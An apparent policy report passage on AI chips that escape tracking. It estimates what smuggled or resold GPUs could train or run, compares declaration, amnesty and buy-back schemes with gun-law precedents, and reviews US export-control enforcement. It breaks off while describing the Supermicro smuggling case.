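A developer also needs computing power for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. A developer could skip much of this work by following a published training method, but not when trying to invent a better one.

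### Why is a scattered stock hard to pool?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, close to the 615,000 it thinks xAI was using at the time. The smuggled chips could in theory complete four training runs the size of Grok 4 in 90 days, but they belong to many owners and are spread across many buildings.

Each owner would need a reason to take part. Public projects offer rewards, which a secret project can't advertise. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, simulated proteins using spare time on volunteers' computers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could do about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, roughly what 10,000 H100s could do in two months.

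Moving the chips to one site would remove the need to coordinate owners, but the site would need a lot of power. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 190 megawatts, including cooling. Matching its peak speed with A100s would take about 320,000 chips and roughly twice the power.

Breakdowns are also more disruptive in a large cluster. At the rate seen in Meta's Llama 3 training run, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have a stoppage about every half hour. An owner without the maker's support would have to find spare parts and technicians elsewhere.

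Networking is the hardest problem for chips at different sites. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different pieces of text, then combine their corrections to the model before any group takes the next step. For a model with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), one set of corrections is 144 gigabytes at 16 bits per number. Uploading it at 110 megabits a second would take nearly three hours, while the computing for each step took about 40 seconds in a recent training run for a model of that size.

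### Training across distant sites

Developers have found ways to send far less data between sites during training. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site take many training steps on its own before the sites combine their changes to the model. Newer methods also compress the changes.

The largest demonstration is Covenant-72B, the 72-billion-parameter run just mentioned. Up to 20 participants at a time trained it over ordinary internet connections, each using at least eight B200 chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The participants exchanged model updates only once every 30 training steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, so they spent 20 minutes computing for every 70 seconds communicating.

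| Run | Parameters | Training text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Chips | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s | 82% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Usually 8 B200s at each of up to 20 sites | 94.5% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | 82% |

The last column differs from utilisation in the training formula, because a chip can be busy and still run well below its peak speed.

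Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the usual way and released in 2023. That score is impressive for a network open to anyone, but it is three years behind the frontier. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run used about 5 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. An owner with 1,000 H100s in one building could do six times as many operations as the Covenant-72B run in 90 days.

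Orion-100B is more relevant to old chips because it was trained on A100s in five US data centres connected over the internet. Each chip held only part of the model, so no participant needed enough memory for all of it. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the chips trained at about 65% of the speed they would have reached side by side. But the run was stopped after two days to save money, when it had processed a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. It showed that the system could work at that size, but it didn't produce a useful model.

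Large companies have better connections between sites. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), its researchers Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues tested a version of DiLoCo in which no site has to wait for the others. Using eight groups of chips, this method produced models of up to 9 billion parameters that were about as good as conventionally trained ones.

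The method also tolerates chip failures well. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue with fewer chips. The method can also mix chip generations, but the slowest group tested was only 18% slower than the fastest, a much smaller gap than the roughly eightfold difference in peak speed between an A100 and a B300.

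How much does quality suffer when there are more sites? In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues studied how DiLoCo behaves as models grow. Epoch AI concludes from their results that going from one site to eight is like cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same, the loss is:

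loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ of the number of sites)

With a loss factor of about 3.5, the 80,000 retired H100s sold to 625 buyers in the earlier resale example could together do the work of about 23,000 H100s in one place. Over 90 days, they could perform 7 × 10^25 operations, about half the estimated total used to train Claude Opus 4. This assumes that all 625 buyers cooperate and that the pattern holds at far more sites than researchers have tested.

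The loss may turn out smaller. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon, 2026) found that a method in which each site exchanges changes with only a few others at a time could significantly outperform DiLoCo when some connections were slower than others.

The scale of training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, mainly because it expects the projects to have trouble gathering enough chips. That seems right for untracked chips, since secrecy makes them even harder to gather.

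### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train last year can be matched with 3 × 10^25 now. Old chips can therefore train better models each year.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. The 95% range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a yearly fall of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold.

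Recent estimates of algorithmic progress are higher. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models catching up with an ability others had already reached. The paper's forecast for the next year is about 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

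These rates differ partly because the newer estimates include post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Matching an existing model can also be much easier than building the first one that good. A developer can train a small model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation makes old chips more useful, but only once someone with newer chips has built the stronger model.

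Better training data also accounts for part of the measured progress, and leading developers spend billions of dollars on it. An owner of old chips would gain little from this unless the data, or models trained on it, became public.

The main dispute is whether small training runs benefit as much from algorithmic progress as large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much computation each had saved. Including estimates from other research, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows as runs get larger.

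That finding matters more for a gaming PC than for the clusters considered here. The researchers' experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and most of the large gains reappeared when they extrapolated to about 10^23. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform 30 times that many operations in 90 days. Future improvements could still favour larger runs.

The table gives rough dates by which a 90-day run on old H100s could match Grok 4's abilities, counting progress from July 2025:

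| Yearly algorithmic progress | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Mid-2029 | Late 2032 |
| 3-fold | Early 2028 | Early 2030 |
| 10-fold | Autumn 2026 | Autumn 2027 |
| 20-fold | Mid-2026 | Early 2027 |

The range is too wide to be much use as a forecast. Grok 4 may also be easier to match than the amount of computation it took suggests. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. But a fixed stock of chips shrinks as it ages. On the middle survival curve, about half of the H100s that are three years old now would be gone in another three years.

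Frontier developers benefit from better algorithms too, and they also add chips, so their lead keeps growing. Training Grok 4 took about 16 times as much computation as 10,000 H100s can do in 90 days. If the largest training run keeps growing 5-fold a year, it will take about 160 times as much as those H100s can do at the end of 2026 and 20,000 times as much three years later. Epoch AI thinks that growth will probably slow before then, because a few developers would be using most of the world's chips and could expand only as fast as companies made more. Even with slower growth, 10,000 old H100s would stay far behind.

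### How many copies of a model could old chips run?

Running a model takes much less computation than training one, but it needs a lot of memory.

This example uses an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, each stored at 8 bits. The model and batch sizes are assumptions, and a different model could change the result severalfold.

1. The model takes up 1 terabyte. Sixteen H100s (two servers) have 1.28 terabytes of memory, which leaves 0.28 for the working notes that the model keeps on each task.
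2. To write one more token for every task, the chips may have to read all 1.28 terabytes. Each H100 can read 3.35 terabytes a second at best. At half that speed, 16 of them take about 0.05 seconds.
3. Each task therefore gets about 20 tokens a second, or roughly 15 words.
4. If 64 agents share the copy, each has about 4 gigabytes for its notes, enough for a fairly long task on an efficient model. (An agent here is one running instance of the model, working through a task with software tools.)

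| H100s | Copies of the model | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 40,000 |
| 100,000 | 6,250 | 400,000 |

Older chips do better on this measure than in H100e. An A100 with 80 gigabytes has less than a third of an H100's peak speed, but it has the same amount of memory and reads it about 60% as fast. The H20 has more memory than an H100 and reads it faster. The 1.5 million H20s sold in China count as about 0.2 million H100e, but by this method they could run about 6 million agents. They would be much slower than H100s at processing long documents, which depends more on peak speed.

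Running models also avoids most of the pooling problem, because separate copies don't have to exchange anything. The 625 buyers of retired H100s could run a total of about 320,000 agents without knowing about each other.

The same chips should also be able to run more agents of a given ability over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of running a model of fixed ability by about a factor of three each year.

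### How good are the models they could run?

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on general ability. For cyber operations, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that gap at six to seven months.

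The gap may not be closing overall. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the general gap had widened slightly since October 2025. But even a year's delay would be short compared with the life of a chip. As long as developers keep releasing strong models for download, an owner of old H100s can get most of the frontier's progress by waiting a few months.

Downloaded models also have weaker protection against misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks it was given in offensive hacking or in biology that could help with medicine or weapons.

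For cyber operations, running these models may matter more than training new ones. Epoch AI reports that a later version, GLM 5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. At October's H100 rental price of $2.74 an hour, $1,000 buys about a day on 16 chips. If the whole cost were chip time, 1,000 H100s could run nearly 6,000 jobs of that size in 90 days.

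A register of chips would not stop a criminal from renting two servers for a day to carry out one attack. The number of untracked chips matters more when someone wants to run thousands of agents for months and can't risk a cloud company noticing.

Reinforcement learning, one kind of training, also consists largely of running models. A model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Scattered chips can run the attempts while a smaller central cluster adjusts the model. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project with a 32-billion-parameter model, the chips running attempts used four times as much computing power as those adjusting the model. Reinforcement learning is probably the most practical way for scattered chips to help improve a model, because their owners can start from an open-weight model and the sites don't have to synchronise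 their work.

### Do old chips fall behind or catch up?

The view that untracked chips will soon stop mattering as frontier AI advances applies to abilities whose value depends on being ahead of someone else. A company competing to sell the best model gains little from matching a two-year-old one, and a government with 10,000 H100s would find it very hard to beat a rival with millions in a race to automate AI research.

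The other view is that some dangers begin at a fixed level of ability, which models on old chips will eventually reach. The clearest example is help with making a biological weapon. A model that can guide a novice through the hard steps is no less dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. Stronger AI might help governments detect an outbreak or develop a vaccine faster, but the pathogen would be just as deadly. Large-scale fraud also fits this view fairly well, since a model only has to be good enough to fool people.

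Cyber operations fit both. An attacker with last year's model may fail against a well-defended company because the defenders have used a newer model to find and fix the same flaws. A hospital running old software may have no such protection, so an attack that works today could still work in three years. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models have already made it unworkable to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users. That is persuasive for abilities these models already have, but a head start of several months on new ones can still help defenders.

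An international agreement to stop developing more powerful AI would considerably weaken the first view. Old chips fall behind only while other developers keep building larger clusters and training larger models. If those developers stopped and algorithms kept improving, models trained on untracked chips would start to catch up.

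## How could existing chips be declared, exempted or given an amnesty?

A law requiring owners to declare their old AI chips by a deadline could probably get most of those chips registered, because a few large companies own most of them and sellers' records name many of the other owners. Few people holding smuggled chips would declare them, because they have little reason to come forward if they then have to give the chips up. Letting them keep the chips would reward some of them for breaking the rules.

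A government has five basic options, which it can combine:

| Option | Who has to act | What goes on record | Smallest holding that counts | Old chips found later | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent exemption | Nobody | Nothing | Does not apply | Legal, unless smuggled | Owners can pass off new chips as old ones |
| Exemption until resale | Seller or exporter | Serial number, new holder, new location | One chip | Legal if nobody has sold or moved them | Chips that stay put never enter the register |
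| Compulsory declaration | Current owner | Serial numbers, holder, location | Set by law, for example 16 H100e | Fine or seizure | Owners with the most to hide stay silent |
| Amnesty | Late or unlawful holder | The same, perhaps with the seller's name | One chip | Full penalties | Holders distrust it, or wait for the next one |
| Buy-back or trade-in | Owner, with a government or chipmaker paying | Serial number and what happened to the chip | One chip | Depends on the rule that goes with it | Attracts the chips that matter least |

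Huizenga's June text for the Chip Security Act in effect exempts chips abroad until they are resold. Ending the exemption at resale suits the second-hand market, where chips are easiest to lose track of.

Buying back a million H100s at the used price of March 2026 would cost $18.5 billion, about 41 times the $450 million that, according to Avellar, the Trump administration requested for all of BIS for 2027. A trade-in would cost governments less, because Nvidia could offer a discount on new chips to owners who wanted to upgrade anyway. The discount would have to be worth more than a broker would pay for the old chips. But if either scheme paid more than the market price, people would buy chips elsewhere to hand them in.

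### What do treaty proposals say about existing chips?

Some proposals barely deal with existing chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls them "a challenge" but suggests that inspectors could perhaps verify the owners and locations of many of them after the fact.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, give much more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft treaty of November 2025 relies on compulsory declaration. It covers any group of chips, in one place or linked together, with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

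Each government would list the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in these clusters, along with the connections between them. It would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved a chip. Owners could keep their chips, but would have to house them in monitored facilities.

The main text gives governments 120 days to find every covered cluster. An appendix sets a staged schedule:

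- clusters above 10,000 H100e on the first day
- clusters above 1,000 H100e by day 10
- clusters above 100 H100e by day 100
- the rest over about two years

The appendix seems more realistic about the smallest clusters. Starting with the largest clusters would quickly cover most of the computing power, but the researchers acknowledge that it would also give governments more time to hide chips.

The proposed treaty sets its limit at 16 H100e partly because a cluster that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the level above which it would ban a training run. Other proposals set higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* lists two that would start regulating clusters at 10^17 and 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s.

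The choice of limit matters most for chips that have been resold. In the earlier resale example, 625 buyers each held 128 retired H100s. A limit of 16 or 100 would cover all of these buyers, while a limit of 1,000 would cover none, even though together they held 80,000 H100e.

Because of its memory test, the treaty would also cover a set of 14 Nvidia H20s. They have only about 2 H100e of computing power, but with 96 gigabytes each, they have more memory than 16 H100s. Testing memory is sensible, since memory largely determines how many AI agents a chip can run.

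Counting chips by cluster instead of by owner leaves a gap, however. A company with one eight-chip server in each of 50 unconnected offices has 400 H100s but no covered cluster. It couldn't easily train a large model on them, but it could run many copies of one. If the aim is to limit how much AI someone can run, the register should count all the chips an owner holds.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie argue for a low threshold for registering chips, because a register costs little to run and makes it easier to add stricter oversight later. They would probably exempt gaming cards, and they hope makers could recall some old data-centre chips and fit them with new security hardware. They expect that a census could fairly easily cover a very high share of chips, but that it could not prove a government has no secret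 data centre, because the government could press companies to falsify their records.

### When does it pay to declare?

If an owner cares only about money, declaring pays when:

cost of declaring < chance of getting caught × loss if caught

The cost of declaring includes whatever the owner has to give up, as well as the paperwork.

Suppose a Malaysian neocloud lawfully bought 5,000 H100s, declaring them costs $50 a chip in staff time and checks ($250,000 in total), and the fine for hiding them is $1,000 a chip ($5 million in total). Declaring costs less than the expected fine if the chance of getting caught is above 5%. That chance might be 80%, because the server maker's records probably name the company. The expected fine would then be $4 million, 16 times the cost of declaring, not counting the loss if Nvidia refused to fill the company's next order.

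The answer changes if the company distrusts the government. At $18,500 each, its chips are worth $92.5 million. If it thinks declaring them creates a 10% risk of losing them in a later crackdown, the expected cost of declaring rises by $9.25 million, and even a lawful owner would do better to stay silent. A promise to pay for any chips the government later takes would remove most of that fear. The US Constitution already requires compensation when the government takes private property, as the MIRI researchers note.

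The numbers are very different for a holder of smuggled chips. CNAS describes a smuggler who handled an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. A company in mainland China that bought 1,000 H100s at that price would have spent $50 million. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so the company could be fined up to $100 million. It could also lose the chips, now worth $18.5 million, for a total loss of up to $118.5 million.

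| Terms on offer | Cost of coming forward | Declaring pays if the chance of getting caught is above |
|---|---|---|
| Give up the chips and pay half the fine | $68.5 million | 58% |
| Give up the chips, no fine | $18.5 million | 16% |
| Sell the chips to the government at half price | $9.25 million | 8% |
| Register and keep the chips, with a 10% fear of losing them anyway | $1.9 million | 1.6% |
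| Register and keep the chips, with full trust in the promise | $50,000 | 0.04% |

The company's chance of suffering the full loss may be around 1%, because the United States can't seize chips in Shenzhen or easily collect a fine there, and Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them. Epoch AI's median detection rate of about 25% is the share of smuggling that comes to light, which is much higher than the chance that a particular buyer gets punished. At a 1% chance, staying silent has an expected cost of $1.2 million, while surrendering the chips costs $18.5 million.

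At those odds, surrendering the chips would be worthwhile only if the fine were about $1.8 billion or a buy-back paid about 94% of the chips' value. The company might register chips it could keep, but only if it thought registering them carried less than about a 6% risk of losing them.

An amnesty is more likely to work for holders whom BIS can reach, such as a Malaysian firm that bought a used server and later learned how it had left the United States. If a firm with similar chips and penalties faced a 20% chance of getting caught, it would make sense to surrender the chips even without compensation, and registering them would be an easy choice.

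Rewards for informants would raise that chance. CNAS proposes a programme modelled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected. If the government collected a $100 million fine, an employee could receive $10 million to $30 million.

Surrender also becomes more attractive as chips age and lose value. If an H100 were worth only $1,900, the price of an old A100 in March 2026, its owner would be better off surrendering it without compensation at a 2% chance of getting caught. But by then the chips would also matter less to the regulator.

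### What happened when people had to declare other things?

Gun laws offer the closest parallels, because governments have often tried to register weapons that people already owned.

The US National Firearms Act of 1934 required people to register machine guns and some other weapons. In January 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't punish someone for failing to register if registering meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using registration details as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offences, according to *National Firearms Act* by ATF, the federal gun regulator. Congress also gave owners a 30-day amnesty starting on November 2, 1968. Owners registered more than 50,000 firearms during the amnesty, according to *Time for another Amnesty?*, an article for collectors in Military Trader.

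Those owners kept their guns, so the amnesty resembled the last row of the table above. Anyone who missed the deadline could never register the weapon and had to give it up, according to DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives’ National Firearms*. Nobody knew how many unregistered weapons existed, so we can't tell whether 50,000 was most of them or a small fraction. Chips are different because chipmakers know how many they sold.

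After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in 1996, Australia's governments banned certain types of gun, paid owners to surrender them, and introduced new licensing and registration rules. Reuter and Mouzos (2003), in *Australia*, describe the programme as a massive buy-back of low-risk guns. Owners handed in about 640,000 guns within 12 months. That was an estimated 40% to 80% of the banned guns, which would leave between 160,000 and 960,000 in private hands.

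Two decades later, officials estimated that Australia's illicit market held more than 260,000 firearms (The Blaze, 2018). Some were guns that owners should have surrendered or registered after 1996, and criminals had obtained others by other means. People handed in nearly 60,000 guns during a new amnesty.

A chip buy-back might also work best on low-risk chips. A university would gladly sell A100s it no longer needed, while someone running a secret project would keep their H100s. But companies own most AI chips and, unlike most gun owners, they have auditors, lenders and suppliers who may ask about undeclared equipment.

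A registration scheme can miss many owners if it offers no payment and little enforcement. Illinois required owners of what it classed as assault weapons to register them by January 1, 2024. About 29,000 people did so, a little over 1% of the 2.4 million people with state firearm-owner cards. Many cardholders had no such weapon, so the compliance rate was higher than that, but nobody knows by how much. Many county sheriffs had said they wouldn't enforce the law, so the chance of getting caught was very low.

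South Africa's first nuclear inventory is a better guide to how a government might declare a stock it had once hidden. The country gave the inventory to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1991 without mentioning that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this only in March 1993. IAEA inspectors compared the declared uranium with the enrichment plant's operating records and eventually concluded that the amounts were consistent.

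So a declaration can account for all the material while leaving out what the owner did with it, and production records can help check the declaration. But South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons and wanted the world to believe it, a motive that a government still using hidden chips would not have. Enrichment also produces waste uranium that inspectors can measure, whereas the only trace of a chip that has left the factory is paperwork.

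BIS already runs a permanent partial amnesty. Under its penalty guidelines, a company that reports its own violation before BIS learns of it generally faces a starting fine about half as large. The company can also ask for permission to keep using or servicing an item whose export broke the rules. This could help the Malaysian firm with the used server. It would help the Chinese company much less, because that company would pay half the fine and lose its chips, so reporting would be worthwhile only if its chance of getting caught were at least 58%.

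### Objections to an amnesty

An amnesty would arguably reward smuggling, since a company that broke the rules in 2024 would get legal chips while a competitor that obeyed them went without. To address this, the amnesty could forgive possession but not the original sale or export, and require holders to name their suppliers. BIS could then pursue the middlemen, who probably matter more to future smuggling than any one buyer. But holders who want to buy from the same supplier again would have another reason not to declare their chips.

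An amnesty could also encourage people to buy smuggled chips and wait for the next amnesty. The United States has avoided this with machine guns by never repeating its 1968 amnesty, the only federal one so far according to The Truth About Guns, a website for gun owners. When Congress considered another in 1999 to correct errors in the register, ATF sent the House a list of ten "disadvantages", according to Eric Larson in Small Arms Review.

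The drawback of that strictness is that someone who inherits an unregistered machine gun has no way to make it legal. Used chips would create similar cases, because a buyer in 2029 might discover that a previous owner had never declared them.

A government could allow late declarations of chips without inviting new smuggling. Makers know when they shipped each serial number, so the amnesty could cover only chips shipped before the day the government announced it. Innocent buyers of those chips could come forward later for a fee that rose each year. Anyone smuggling newer chips would not be covered, though they might still hope for another amnesty.

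The hardest objection to an amnesty is that many of these chips are in China, whose government benefits from them. Chinese holders barely fear American penalties, so an American amnesty would give them little reason to declare their chips, and officials in Beijing might tell them to ignore it. I don't think any amnesty design can solve this problem without China's cooperation.

Under an international agreement, the United States could drop its claims over smuggled chips if China declared them, and each side would learn something about the other's stock. The draft treaty depends on such a deal because it relies on each government to search its own territory. The MIRI researchers recognise that a government could deliberately search badly, so they would add foreign inspectors and intelligence gathering.

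Malaysia and Singapore are easier cases. Their companies gain from the chip trade, but both countries also want reliable access to new chips, which the United States can offer.

### Checking declarations against sales records

A declaration is most useful when someone can compare it with a list that the owner didn't write. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes comparing a global register with factory logs, customs documents and purchase records. The law already gives BIS some power to demand export records. The MIRI researchers propose collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers, server makers and distributors.

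Suppose a country asks its owners to declare every H100. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Entry | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| New chips shipped in, from sellers' records | 100,000 | ±3,000 |
| Used chips imported | +4,000 | ±2,000 |
| Chips re-exported | −6,000 | ±1,000 |
| Chips scrapped | −3,000 | ±2,000 |
| Expected in the country | 95,000 | ±4,200 |
| Declared by owners | 88,000 | |
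| Gap | 7,000 | ±4,200 |

If the four errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 4,200, which puts the gap between about 2,800 and 11,200 chips. Some chips are probably missing, but the regulator can't tell whether it is looking for one small dealer's stock or a large cluster. If all the errors were in the same direction, they would add up to 8,000 and could explain the whole gap.

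Comparing serial numbers is more accurate than comparing totals. Suppose that 86,000 of the declared chips match the records and 2,000 don't appear in them. Then 9,000 of the expected chips are missing. Comparing totals would show a shortfall of only 7,000, because the 2,000 chips from an unknown source would offset part of it. Investigators can also question the last known buyer of each missing chip.

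A matching serial number still doesn't prove that the chip is there. Avellar reports that prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege the smugglers put serial-number stickers on dummy servers to fool inspectors. If a chip has a usable secret key, having it sign a message with that key is a stronger test.

Comparing totals works much less well for the whole world. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten try a version of this in *How to Catch a GPU*. They subtract what Epoch AI traced to named companies from its total of 20.2 million, which leaves 4.5 million. (They describe these figures as numbers of chips, but the figures match Epoch AI's estimates in H100e.) Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

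The limit is very rough, since a 5% error in the sales estimate would be as large as the million. Records from the chipmakers would remove most of that error for first sales, but not for resales. By the end of 2026, the stock may be about 50 million H100e. A 2% error would then be a million H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

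## What can enforcement agencies do about untracked chips now?

Enforcement agencies can find some untracked chips through sales records, tips and visits to data centres. But BIS had only 25 enforcement officials stationed abroad in mid-2026, so it has to choose which ones to look for. It has little chance of recovering chips that smugglers have already moved into mainland China, though it can pursue the people who sent them.

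### Which tools work on old chips?

None of these tools needs a tracking feature on the chip:

| Tool | What it can find among chips sold years ago | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | The first buyer, and sometimes a later border crossing | A resale inside one country leaves no customs record |
| Tips and self-disclosure | Old schemes that an employee, rival or seller knows about | Somebody has to come forward |
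| End-use checks (visits by US officials) | Whether the chips are still at the declared address | Officials need an address and permission to enter |
| Visits by the seller | The same | The customer can refuse |
| Hidden trackers | Where a used server goes next | Agents have to hear about the sale in advance |
| Prosecutions | Earlier shipments by the same people | Cases take years, and a conviction doesn't bring the chips back |
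| Remote-access rules | Chinese customers of data centres abroad | Owners who hide their chips won't apply for a licence |

Location trackers are mainly useful for new sales. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put trackers in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. Agents can't use this method to track a server that reached Malaysia in 2023 unless the owner sells it and they can put a tracker in the shipment before it leaves.

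Sellers can visit their customers to check for missing chips, but a visit may not show where those chips went. When Nvidia visited Megaspeed, it found about 50,000 fewer GPUs than Megaspeed had reportedly imported. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Megaspeed had blocked some efforts to inspect shipments and that the Justice Department is also investigating.

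At the hearing, Huang admitted for the first time that smugglers were taking Nvidia chips to China, as NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes. But he maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. His admission makes it hard for anyone in the industry to keep denying that smuggling happens, but it doesn't help estimate how much there is.

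The hearing could also help preserve old sales records. Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, said he would demand that Nvidia keep all documents related to the inquiry (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Exporters could otherwise start discarding their oldest H100 records in early 2028.

Remote-access rules differ from the other tools because they govern who uses a chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls cloud access a "path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy restricted chips. It describes limits on this access as a shift from blocking shipments to managing how companies accumulate and use computing power over time.

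The licensing requirements that the Commerce Department introduced in November 2026 for some overseas data centres could affect old chips even if they stay where they are. An H100 server that stays in Johor with the same owner falls outside most export rules, but renting it to a new Chinese customer might require a licence if the data centre is large enough. Licence applications could also give BIS a list of large clusters it had no record of, but they are unlikely to reveal a small operator who rents out a few hundred smuggled chips.

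### How many checks can BIS make?

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions in the 2026 fiscal year, including the 25 officials abroad. In testimony to Congress in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, asked for 669 positions and 65 officials abroad (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said the enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, 1,786 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. If the number of checks grew in proportion to the requested overseas staff, BIS could make about 4,800 a year. But these checks cover everything BIS controls, including aircraft parts and machine tools, and AI chips are only a small part of that.

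Two 2026 audits suggest that BIS could also get more out of the checks it already makes. The first, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts*, covers China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports there for a post-shipment check, or roughly one in 10,000. Of the 642 checks it selected over five years, 99 were still open in its records at the time of the audit, and officials had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of the problem from the audit.

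The other audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), looked at exports that might end up in Russia or Belarus. One specialist searched the past 12 months for suspicious transactions, and another searched the past five years. A 12-month search would miss an H100 sold in 2023. The specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and one senior official compared the work to looking for a needle in a haystack.

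Of 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus, 38 found signs of a violation. Officials couldn't complete another 94, for reasons such as a company refusing to cooperate or having no office at its address. For old chips, the incomplete checks may be more useful leads, since vanished buyers are typical of smuggling through shell companies. But BIS didn't always follow them up. It had left 15 of those 94 companies off its internal watch list, and added 19 only after the auditors asked.

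Cases are also slow. The auditors say BIS generally takes four to five years to investigate and close one. By then, about a third of the chips in a shipment would have left service, based on the middle survival curve.

### What happened in the Supermicro case?

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

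1. A company in Southeast Asia bought Supermicro servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips. Workers had assembled the servers in the United States, according to Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.
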